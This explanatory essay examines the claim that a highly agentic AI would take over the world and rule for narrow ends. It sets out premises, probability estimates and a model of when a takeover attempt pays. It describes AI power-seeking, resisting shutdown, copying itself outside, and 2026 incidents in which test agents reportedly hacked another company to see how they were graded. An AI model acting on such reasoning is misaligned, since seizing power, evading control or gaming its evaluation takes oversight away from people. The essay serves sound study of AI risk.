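# Would a highly agentic AI seize control of the world and run it for narrow ends?

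## The claim and the ideas behind it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize so much power that people no longer decide how to run the world. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about the possibility since at least the early 2000s. Most of the worry concerns AI agents, which are systems that choose actions because they expect those actions to achieve their goals. The full claim is that a highly agentic AI, able to plan and act on its own over long periods, would take control of the world and run it for ends that leave out most of what people value.

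This claim combines two separate ones. The first is that a highly agentic AI would seize control of the world. The second is that, once in control, it would rule for narrow ends, such as making a single product or fulfilling the wishes of a handful of people. Either can be true while the other is false, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other.

### Getting power and using it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave examples of a single ruler that does not serve narrow ends. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom also imagines a machine singleton that its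 inhabitants barely notice, because it guarantees security in the background and leaves them to pursue their own aims. If an AI took power by force and then governed like that, it would have carried out a takeover and people would have lost the final say, but the world would not be run for narrow ends.

An AI could also serve narrow ends while obeying its makers. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned that the developers of a very powerful AI might give it the goal of serving only a small group, such as themselves or whoever commissioned the work. AI systems could also gain control without a coup. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary of the case that AI threatens human existence, includes a gradual route in which AI systems come to control the future because their greater intelligence lets them gain more power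 and resources than people do.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney lists several reasons for thinking that a power-seeking AI with superhuman abilities would be catastrophic. Humanity's loss of power might itself be a catastrophe. The AI's goals might be terrible for people once it achieved them. Or its best means of gaining power might involve killing or enslaving people, whatever it meant to do afterwards. Only the worry about the AI's goals concerns narrow ends. So someone who watches an AI agent break out of a test environment learns something about how it gets resources, but almost nothing about what it would do if it controlled the world.

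### What an AI agent is

Tarsney describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals for and beliefs about the external world, and that act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. Agency in this sense comes in degrees. Whether every sufficiently capable AI must have it is debated, but Tarsney expects people to build increasingly agentic systems anyway, because a system that can carry out a complex plan can replace human labour.

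Most current agents start from a language model. Developers train a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then train it further by rewarding outputs that people or automatic tests score highly. This model responds to a prompt and stops, which is not very agentic. To turn it into an agent, developers place it inside a program that runs in a loop. A person states an objective in ordinary language. The model writes a plan, and the program carries out the next step, for example by running code or opening a web page. The program sends the result back to the model, which revises the plan and proposes another step. The loop continues until the model outputs that the objective is complete or something else stops it.

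An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help with something else. In an example Tarsney takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an agent whose final goal is to fetch coffee has an instrumental goal of staying switched on, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. "Wants" here means that the system tends to pick the actions it predicts will lead to the outcome, and implies nothing about feelings.

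An AI system is misaligned when it has goals that the people who built or used it did not intend and would not want. This can happen in an agent built around a language model because its behaviour depends on both the objective the user types and the tendencies training has left in the model, which can conflict. The term has become contentious. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object that when investigators concentrate on a model's behaviour, they neglect the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made. This concern about blame is compatible with the definition, because a company can be fully responsible for a misaligned system.

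### Where the claim came from

The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This happens because a well-meaning team of programmers made a mistake in designing its goal system. Paperclips stand in for any arbitrary goal that leaves no room for people. The example is vivid partly because a single goal explains both why the AI takes over and why it then uses the world so narrowly, but this makes it easy to miss that these are separate steps.

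Bostrom's paper did not explain in general terms why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal would do harm. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro took up that question in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which was published in conference proceedings in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

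*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, explains the reasoning using a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will rate being switched off as a very bad outcome and act to prevent it. More matter, energy and time make almost any goal easier to reach, so the robot will also try to acquire these, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts.

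Omohundro also argued that such a system would protect its goals. If it can rewrite its own software, an improvement benefits the system for the rest of its existence, but a careless change could leave it pursuing something else for just as long. It therefore has reason to study itself and to write its goals down as a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The system has reason to adopt such a rule because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Once the system has a utility function, it will normally protect that function, because a future self with different goals would work against its present ones. Omohundro called for careful design but did not argue that disaster was inevitable.

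Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned these ideas into two theses that later writers on both sides still use. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be highly intelligent in this sense and care only about the decimals of pi. Bostrom answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and feel bound by them. He argues that even if such truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

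The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because those goals serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" for these, because people can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling an urge to, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble. Even a goal that seems limited may not restrain an agent. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, if doing so sacrifices nothing it cares about.

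Both theses are weaker than the claim people often think they prove. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and a superintelligence that cares deeply about human welfare is as possible as one that counts grains of sand. Bostrom added that an agent with a simple goal, like counting sand, is probably easier to build. But he was writing before developers could state an agent's objective in ordinary language. Tarsney cites later work by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that agents built around language models are easier to align reliably than agents trained by reward alone (reinforcement learning).

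A more important qualification to instrumental convergence is that Bostrom derives the goal of unlimited resources for a superintelligent singleton, an agent that already faces no serious opposition. For an agent that can't expand easily, or that has rivals of similar power, Bostrom says that acquiring more may not be worth the effort. This part of the argument is therefore a better guide to what an agent would do once in power than to whether it would try to take power. Philosophers and computer scientists have since tried to settle the second question with formal proofs, with mixed results.

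In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined the two theses with the claim that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or dominate everyone else, and so become a singleton. Its goals need not resemble human ones, and it would probably have reason to gather resources without limit, including those people depend on and are made of. The book compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014) reproduces this comparison.

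### How the question became public in 2026

For most of the following decade, this was a debate among specialists about machines that did not exist. By late 2026 the strongest AI agents can work in large groups and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by March 2026 Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could hack as well as a nation state. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that in July hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find out how the test was grading them. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote a widely shared post about the fears of people inside the leading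 laboratories. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for the industry to slow down and said a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could be six to twelve months away. By early November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the Hugging Face incident.

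### Who defends the claim and who rejects it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the strongest form of the claim. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), an essay they co-wrote, argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. They expect human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods. That outcome is more extreme than the claim requires, since an AI could run the world for narrow ends and leave people alive.

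Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is also worried. He praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book and signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could sign that statement without thinking a takeover is likely, so his signature is evidence of serious concern but little more.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That estimate is about ability, and whether such a system would use the ability depends on its goals. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

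Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, rejects the claim. *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, gives his main reasons. He argues that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate everyone. Michael I. Jordan, another machine learning pioneer, also calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026).

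LeCun has a different argument about the 2026 incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the agents had developed an agenda of their own, but a weaker reply to Omohundro, whose chess robot also does what it was built to do, and breaks into other machines because that helps it play chess.

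The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the claim because they see AI as a normal technology, a tool that people can keep under control without a breakthrough in alignment. They do take the incidents of the summer of 2026 seriously. In their September 2026 essay, they look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely treated those incidents as a crisis for alignment.

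## The premises a takeover story needs, and how to put numbers on them

The claim that an AI would seize the world and run it for narrow ends holds only if several separate things are true. Listing them lets a reader look for evidence on each one, and notice which ones a particular scenario assumes without argument. There is more than one way to divide the claim. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, criticises a version with much the same three steps that Yudkowsky and Soares use: AI systems will have goals, the goals will be bad ones, and the systems will be able to act on them. This version is compact, but it leaves out whether an AI with bad goals would find a takeover worth attempting, and it treats getting control and keeping it as one thing. Six premises keep these apart:

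- Agency: the system pursues outcomes coherently over long periods.
- Goals: its goals are misaligned and broadly scoped, meaning that they reach so far in time and scale that more resources always help.
- Payoff: judged by those goals, attempting a takeover is better than the best thing the system could do lawfully.
- Seizure: the attempt succeeds.
- Permanence: the system keeps control afterwards.
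- Narrow use: it runs the world for ends that leave out most of what people value.

To see how the premises apply, suppose a large logistics company puts an AI in charge of its warehouses, trucks, contracts and hiring, and the owners tell it to raise profit over the next five years.

To be highly agentic, this AI would need more than skill at each task. It would have to direct thousands of decisions about prices, routes and staff toward a single outcome for years. Grace describes an alternative in which AI systems plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never search for strange new ways to do so, because their designers built them to follow a different pattern of behaviour.

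The Goals premise requires the AI's goal to be both misaligned and broadly scoped, and the AI could meet one condition without the other. If it falsified the accounts to hit its target, it would be misaligned, since the owners want real profit, but its goal might still cover only the one company and the five years. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales illustrates scope with a stock-trading system. The system's goal is broadly scoped if it is to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, and narrowly scoped if it is to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. The owners' instruction falls somewhere in between, because it has a deadline but no upper limit on profit.

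For Payoff to hold, a takeover has to beat whatever the AI could earn by running the company well with the money, trucks and lawyers it already controls. Seizure and Permanence are separate premises because the AI might take over a country's ports and lose them a month later. Narrow use concerns what the AI does with control it keeps. An AI that ran the whole world as a freight business would meet this premise, but one that seized control to protect the company and then left people to live and govern themselves much as before would not.

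Each premise assumes the ones before it. If any of them is false, this story fails, but something bad may still happen. For example, a failed attempt to seize control could kill a great many people.

### Power-to and power-over

Many takeover stories give good reasons to expect AI systems to gain power, and then conclude that people will lose it. Bales argues that this step can hide a change in what "power" means. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. If one person has illegitimate power over another, the other person has lost power by definition. But one person's gain in power-to need not reduce anyone else's. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power-to by becoming rich, and the patients who recover gain it too.

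The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. This thesis is about power-to, and it doesn't imply on its own that anyone else loses out. If the logistics AI finds a way of loading trucks that halves the fuel bill, it gains power-to, and the shops it supplies may get cheaper deliveries. It gains power-over if it becomes the only carrier a region's food shops can use and then dictates what they sell.

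A good takeover story needs to explain why the AI's gain would be people's loss. Bales describes several possible reasons. An AI might want power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. It might also take resources that people need, or change the world in ways that make it harder for people to live in.

Forcing people to work makes sense only if it gains more than trading with them, and nations often gain more from each other's work through trade than through force. A sufficiently capable AI might have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human anger, so it would have little reason to control people. They would still be at risk if it wanted the resources they live on, because it could take those without controlling anyone.

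A story should also make clear what people lose. Bales separates three kinds of human disempowerment:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Legitimate power-over is different. A basketball coach who decides the training schedule, with the players' consent and for their benefit, doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation: AI systems undermine people's capacity to build good lives, for example by depriving them of food, shelter or social ties.
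- Disenfranchisement: humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

One can happen without the others. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation of their own. The people could live well, but they would have a say in almost nothing that happened. Conversely, the logistics AI could dominate its drivers while every government carried on as usual.

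AI takeover here means disenfranchisement, in which people no longer decide how to run the world. Scenarios often begin with something smaller, such as an AI that blackmails an employee or shuts down a power station, and end with disenfranchisement or extinction. They need to include the steps in between. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if we grant the assumptions of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which include AI systems that are far more capable than people and have broadly scoped goals. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

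### Carlsmith's estimate

One way to estimate the probability of a takeover is to give each premise a probability and multiply them. Carlsmith (2021), then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this for a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and those models are reasonably accurate about what gaining power over people would achieve. Each probability is for events by 2070 and assumes that all earlier premises are true.

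| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
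| High-impact failure: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He put alignment difficulty at 40% partly because developers select systems that score well on tests, without directly controlling or understanding what those systems aim at, so faults are likely. But selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might remove much of it. He expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, which is one reason he left a 35% chance that the damage would stay below $1 trillion. He also noted that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on that scale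 falls far short of disempowering everyone.

His list partly overlaps with the six premises above. Feasibility and incentives are mostly about whether anyone will build a highly agentic AI, while the Agency premise is about what such a system is like. Alignment difficulty is close to Goals. He has no separate premise for Payoff, because his definition of misalignment already includes the decision to try: a system is misaligned only if it would seek power in situations it encounters. He examined that decision more closely in later work. His disempowerment premise combines Seizure and Permanence.

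His catastrophe premise is the closest to Narrow use, but the two differ. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. He allowed that the premise could be false if the AI systems in charge would create a good future themselves, and he wrote that he hadn't thought about it very much. So his 95% is weak evidence about how an AI would rule.

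In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. In his original analysis, low and high values for each premise gave a product ranging from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate at the time moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Companies now build and sell AI agents, so a reader in 2026 may want to set feasibility and incentives to 100%. With the other premises unchanged, the estimate becomes 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. This is only an exercise, because Carlsmith chose 40% for alignment difficulty with 50 years of further research in mind. If the systems he described arrive decades early, researchers will have had less time to solve the problem, and the 40% should probably be higher.

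### How multiplying can mislead

Every figure in a chain like this has to be conditional on the earlier premises. Someone who considers Seizure on its own might give the logistics AI a 5% chance of defeating the world's governments. But Seizure comes after Payoff, so its probability should assume that a capable planner has already compared the attempt with running the company lawfully and found the attempt better. Unless the AI has misjudged its chances, it would rarely give up a safe and profitable business for a 5% chance of success, which means the conditional figure should be much higher. A person who gives Payoff a low probability because the attempt would probably fail, and then multiplies by 5%, has counted the same doubt twice.

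The number of premises can also affect the answer. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, pointed out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If they put about 50% on each of *n* premises, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three premises and about 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy.

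Carlsmith knew about the problem and had tried to reduce it by restating his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares was unconvinced, because 5% lies between the chance of three coin tosses all landing heads (12.5%) and the chance of six doing so (about 1.6%). Soares's own figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly filled in the six-premise version, he got 69%. Dividing the argument more finely lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though he was watching for the effect.

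Some claims do depend on many things happening, however. Carlsmith replied that anyone who predicts that lightning will strike a lottery winner during a shark attack should multiply the probabilities and get a tiny number. In his view, the skill is to split an argument into premises that are really separate, and to make any hidden common cause its own premise. Very rapid AI progress could be one such premise, because it would make both Seizure and Permanence more likely. Carlsmith also told Soares that he was thinking of revising his disempowerment figure, since worse outcomes are already more likely in a world where power-seeking AI has done $1 trillion of damage.

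Even with better conditional figures, multiplying the probabilities of one story's premises gives only the probability of that story. This is a lower bound on the total, because other routes may lead to the same outcome. AI systems might come to run the world because people hand them one job after another, without any system attempting a seizure. Or many systems with narrowly scoped goals might together take what people need, a possibility that Bales raises but doesn't analyse. Carlsmith accepted that his figure was a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios outside his premises. Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low, both because of routes like these and because of how Carlsmith had framed the argument.

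The same dispute came up over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In a review, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent agents. He then gave a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%, which he called insanely high for a risk of this kind.

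*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists routes that these stages miss, such as a single rogue system holding humanity hostage while most others behave well. It also gives an example in which a long chain makes the risk look too high. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance of disaster comes to 63%, although this person knows nothing in particular about a year like 2093. The blogger's defence was that he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier ones. Whether he did so well enough depends on how strongly the failures are connected, which can't be determined by arithmetic.

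### Starting from survival

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive AI. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research toward such AI. In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In oversight, people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

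The calculation is like tossing four weighted coins, where humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of tails, each conditional on the earlier coins having landed tails.

Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of beliefs. If each of the four survival stories has a 50% chance, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each it falls to 0.01%, and at 10% each it rises to 65.61%, so a ninefold difference in the probability of each story produces a more than 6,000-fold difference in the probability of destruction. Someone who relies mainly on alignment might give technical plateau 10%, cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, which makes destruction 21.6% likely. Someone who puts most hope in a ban might give technical plateau 5%, cultural plateau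 30%, alignment 20% and oversight 10%, which makes it 47.88% likely. For a person who gives each story between 5% and 25%, the paper puts the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

They use this method to argue that a very low estimate takes a lot of confidence. A person who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist. To keep the overall probability of destruction below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then work.

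This is a useful demand to make of sceptics, who otherwise only have to find flaws in someone else's story. But it doesn't answer Soares's objection. Destruction still requires four failures in a row, so giving each even odds makes the probability of destruction only 1 in 16. Soares wanted a different reversal, in which survival requires several things to go right. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

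It helps to calculate both the chance of catastrophe from one list and the chance of survival from the other. A person who gets 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival has accounted for only 27.5% of the possibilities, so either the numbers are wrong or the lists leave out important routes.

Cappelen and colleagues use "destruction" to mean extinction, a drastic and very long-lasting fall in population, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. An AI takeover that left people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, like Bostrom's machine singleton that its inhabitants barely notice, would therefore count as survival. Their estimates also cover a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's stop at 2070. When a critic argued that alignment is more likely than they allow, Cappelen and colleagues replied that over thousands of years even nation states pose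 a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. That may be right, but figures for such a long period are a poor guide to this century.

### Recent estimates

Published estimates differ in the same way, so the exact question matters as much as the number. In the best-known survey, from 2023, AI researchers gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording repeated in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question and got far higher answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported the answers of 241 language models to the researchers' question. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*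 (2026) includes personal estimates by some people who work on AI safety, collected in October.

| Who answered | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event (published March 2026) | Nearly the same question | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | The researchers' question | About 10% |
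| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Extinction within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction, no date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, September 2026 | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

None of these is an estimate of AI takeover. All of them would count terrorists using an AI to design a disease that killed everyone. The researchers' question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the median of 5% doesn't show how likely respondents thought it was that people would survive under an AI's rule. None of the estimates addresses whether such an AI would rule for narrow ends.

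The surveys are also limited by who answers them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and that results vary substantially with the wording of a question. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about existential risk, which probably explains part of the gap between its answers and the researchers'. The language models' answers add little independent evidence because the models learned from human writing, including these arguments and surveys.

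The people who gave personal estimates know current systems well, but their estimates are hard to compare. Williams's estimate is 70% if governments and companies do nothing to slow down, while Hubinger's has no such condition.

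## What kind of agent would attempt a takeover

The Agency and Payoff premises are about the AI itself, which must be the sort of system that could pursue a takeover and must have a reason to try. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) asks what must be true of an AI before it would rationally try to take over the world. To count as trying, the AI must choose a plan partly because it predicts the plan will lead to a takeover. The framework also covers smaller acts, such as resisting shutdown or copying itself to outside computers.

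### What the agent must be able to do

The AI first needs to be able to plan, which means searching through possible courses of action, comparing them by some standard and carrying one out. A plan must also be driving its behaviour at the time, which is a separate condition because a system can have an ability without using it. For example, a language model might be able to write an excellent plan, yet produce a particular answer without predicting the answer's effects or preferring them to other effects.

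The AI must then stick to its plan. Carlsmith compares an AI that doesn't to people who resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't go. The logistics AI might decide in March to gain control of the country's ports, but if by June it has gone back to improving truck routes, the plan will fail.

The agent must also consider takeover as a possible plan. This requires enough knowledge of the world to see how an AI could gain that much power and what it could do with it. Even a well-informed agent may not consider takeover. Someone who goes to fetch coffee doesn't think of conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. But an agent can also overlook a plan it would have chosen, like Carlsmith's example of a sociopath who feels no guilt but has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour. An AI that is harmless for this reason stays harmless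 only until it considers the plan. Developers might be able to prevent that if they learned to filter the plans an AI considers.

The remaining conditions concern what the AI wants. Its motivation has to be at least partly about causing outcomes in the world, because power is useful for causing them. An AI that cared only about answering each question honestly, whatever happened next, would have no use for power. The outcome doesn't have to be a final goal. An AI might want only to act in ways an ideal judge would approve of, but if the judge would approve of it curing a disease, the AI has a reason to want whatever helps cure it.

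Finally, the AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time both to take over and to use the power afterwards.

The logistics AI would meet several of these conditions just by doing its job well, because running a large company for five years requires planning, keeping to plans and caring about results. It may not meet the others, since its search may never include a takeover and five years may not be long enough.

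### How far the agent's goals reach

Carlsmith calls the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments. Companies want AI systems that can make money over the next year, so developers will probably build systems that care about outcomes at least that far ahead. The classic arguments often assume that the AI will care about the entire future of every part of the universe it could affect, but companies' interest in the next year's profits doesn't support that assumption.

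In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that he sees no strong argument that AI systems with unlimited time horizons would be commercially useful, and that many tasks end too soon for a large grab for power to be useful. Grace argues that people often have goals years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so their employees, human or artificial, have little need to pursue goals that distant.

Whether an AI's time horizon is long enough for a takeover to be useful depends on how quickly it could take over. The logistics AI's deadline would rule out a takeover if gaining control of the world and putting it to use took ten years, but would leave plenty of time if it took six months. Carlsmith's examples of useful work with a fairly long horizon include managing someone's retirement savings and helping a company grow over the next five years. The second is close to what the owners of the logistics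 company want.

Developers could also create a longer horizon by accident. Carlsmith imagines a system that is trained to be harmless and ends up wanting to minimise harm even in the distant future. Some users will also want a flexible horizon, since an adviser that ignores everything after twelve months will miss an investment that pays off in the thirteenth.

Whether an agent would gain from controlling the whole world depends on the scope of its goal as well as how far ahead it plans. Keeping one bridge standing until 2080 is a long-term goal, but it requires very little. Of Bales's two stock-trading systems, the one that only has to advise on a single trade doesn't need to control a government, but the one that aims to make as much money as possible could always use another mine, factory or computer to make more. It might also treat minor human interference as a threat, because even that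 would slightly reduce what it can achieve.

Bales's idea of scope includes how much an agent cares about tiny changes in probability. An agent with a narrowly scoped goal stops once success is likely enough. By this test, Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips has a broadly scoped goal, even though the goal sounds small.

Bales allows one exception, in which taking control is so easy that a coalition of AI systems with narrowly scoped goals might agree to seize it and use it for every member's benefit, because that was the easiest way for each to get what it wanted. He thinks this relies on strong assumptions about how powerful AI systems will be and how well they can coordinate. Without such a coalition, a takeover scenario requires an agent with a broadly scoped goal, and Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such goals.

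### When an attempt would pay

An agent can have some reason to want power without having enough reason to try to seize it. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under another name, and if she fails, the police may catch her. She will also have to lie and steal. Her alternative is to keep doing her job. The $10 million would be useful for almost anything she might want, but whether she tries to steal it also depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money on those terms, how strongly she objects to theft and how much she fears getting caught.

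A simple calculation combines these considerations. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and its best lawful option at *b*. Its aversion to the acts that an attempt requires lowers the attempt's value by *c*, whether or not it succeeds. If the chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth *p* − *c* on average, so it beats the lawful option only if *p* is greater than *b* + *c*.

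To use invented numbers, suppose the logistics AI can get most of the profit it wants by running the company well, so *b* is 0.6. If its training has left it somewhat unwilling to break laws and hurt people, *c* might be 0.2. It would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 80%. Now suppose instead that it wants as much profit as possible, with no deadline, and has no aversion to crime. Even a very well-run freight company earns very little compared with what the whole world's resources could produce, so *b* might be 0.05. With *c* at 0, any chance of success above 5% would be enough.

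| Version of the logistics AI | *b* | *c* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year goal, some aversion | 0.6 | 0.2 | Above 80% |
| Five-year goal, strong aversion | 0.6 | 0.4 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Unlimited goal, no aversion | 0.05 | 0 | Above 5% |
| Unlimited goal, some aversion | 0.05 | 0.2 | Above 25% |
| Unlimited goal, no aversion, gains shared among four AI systems | 0.2 | 0 | Above 20% |

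The last row reflects Carlsmith's point that an AI that needs help from systems with different goals will probably have to share what they win. If it rates the whole world at 100 points and its lawful business at 5, a quarter of the world is worth about 25 points, and 5 divided by 25 is 0.2.

Fear of failure raises *b*, though it has no separate term because the scale always sets failure at 0. Suppose the AI rates success at 100 points, lawful business at 60 and failure at 0, so *b* is 0.6. If failure would instead mean deletion, which the AI rates at −100, lawful business is 160 points above failure and success is 200 points above it, so *b* rises to 0.8.

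An AI also has less reason to attempt a takeover if doing so would damage what it wants to control. Carlsmith contrasts being handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with having to destroy it in a nuclear attack in order to rule it. If the logistics AI could win only by starting a war that wrecked the ports and ruined its customers, success might be worth 75 points instead of 100. With lawful business still worth 60 and failure 0, *b* would again rise to 0.8.

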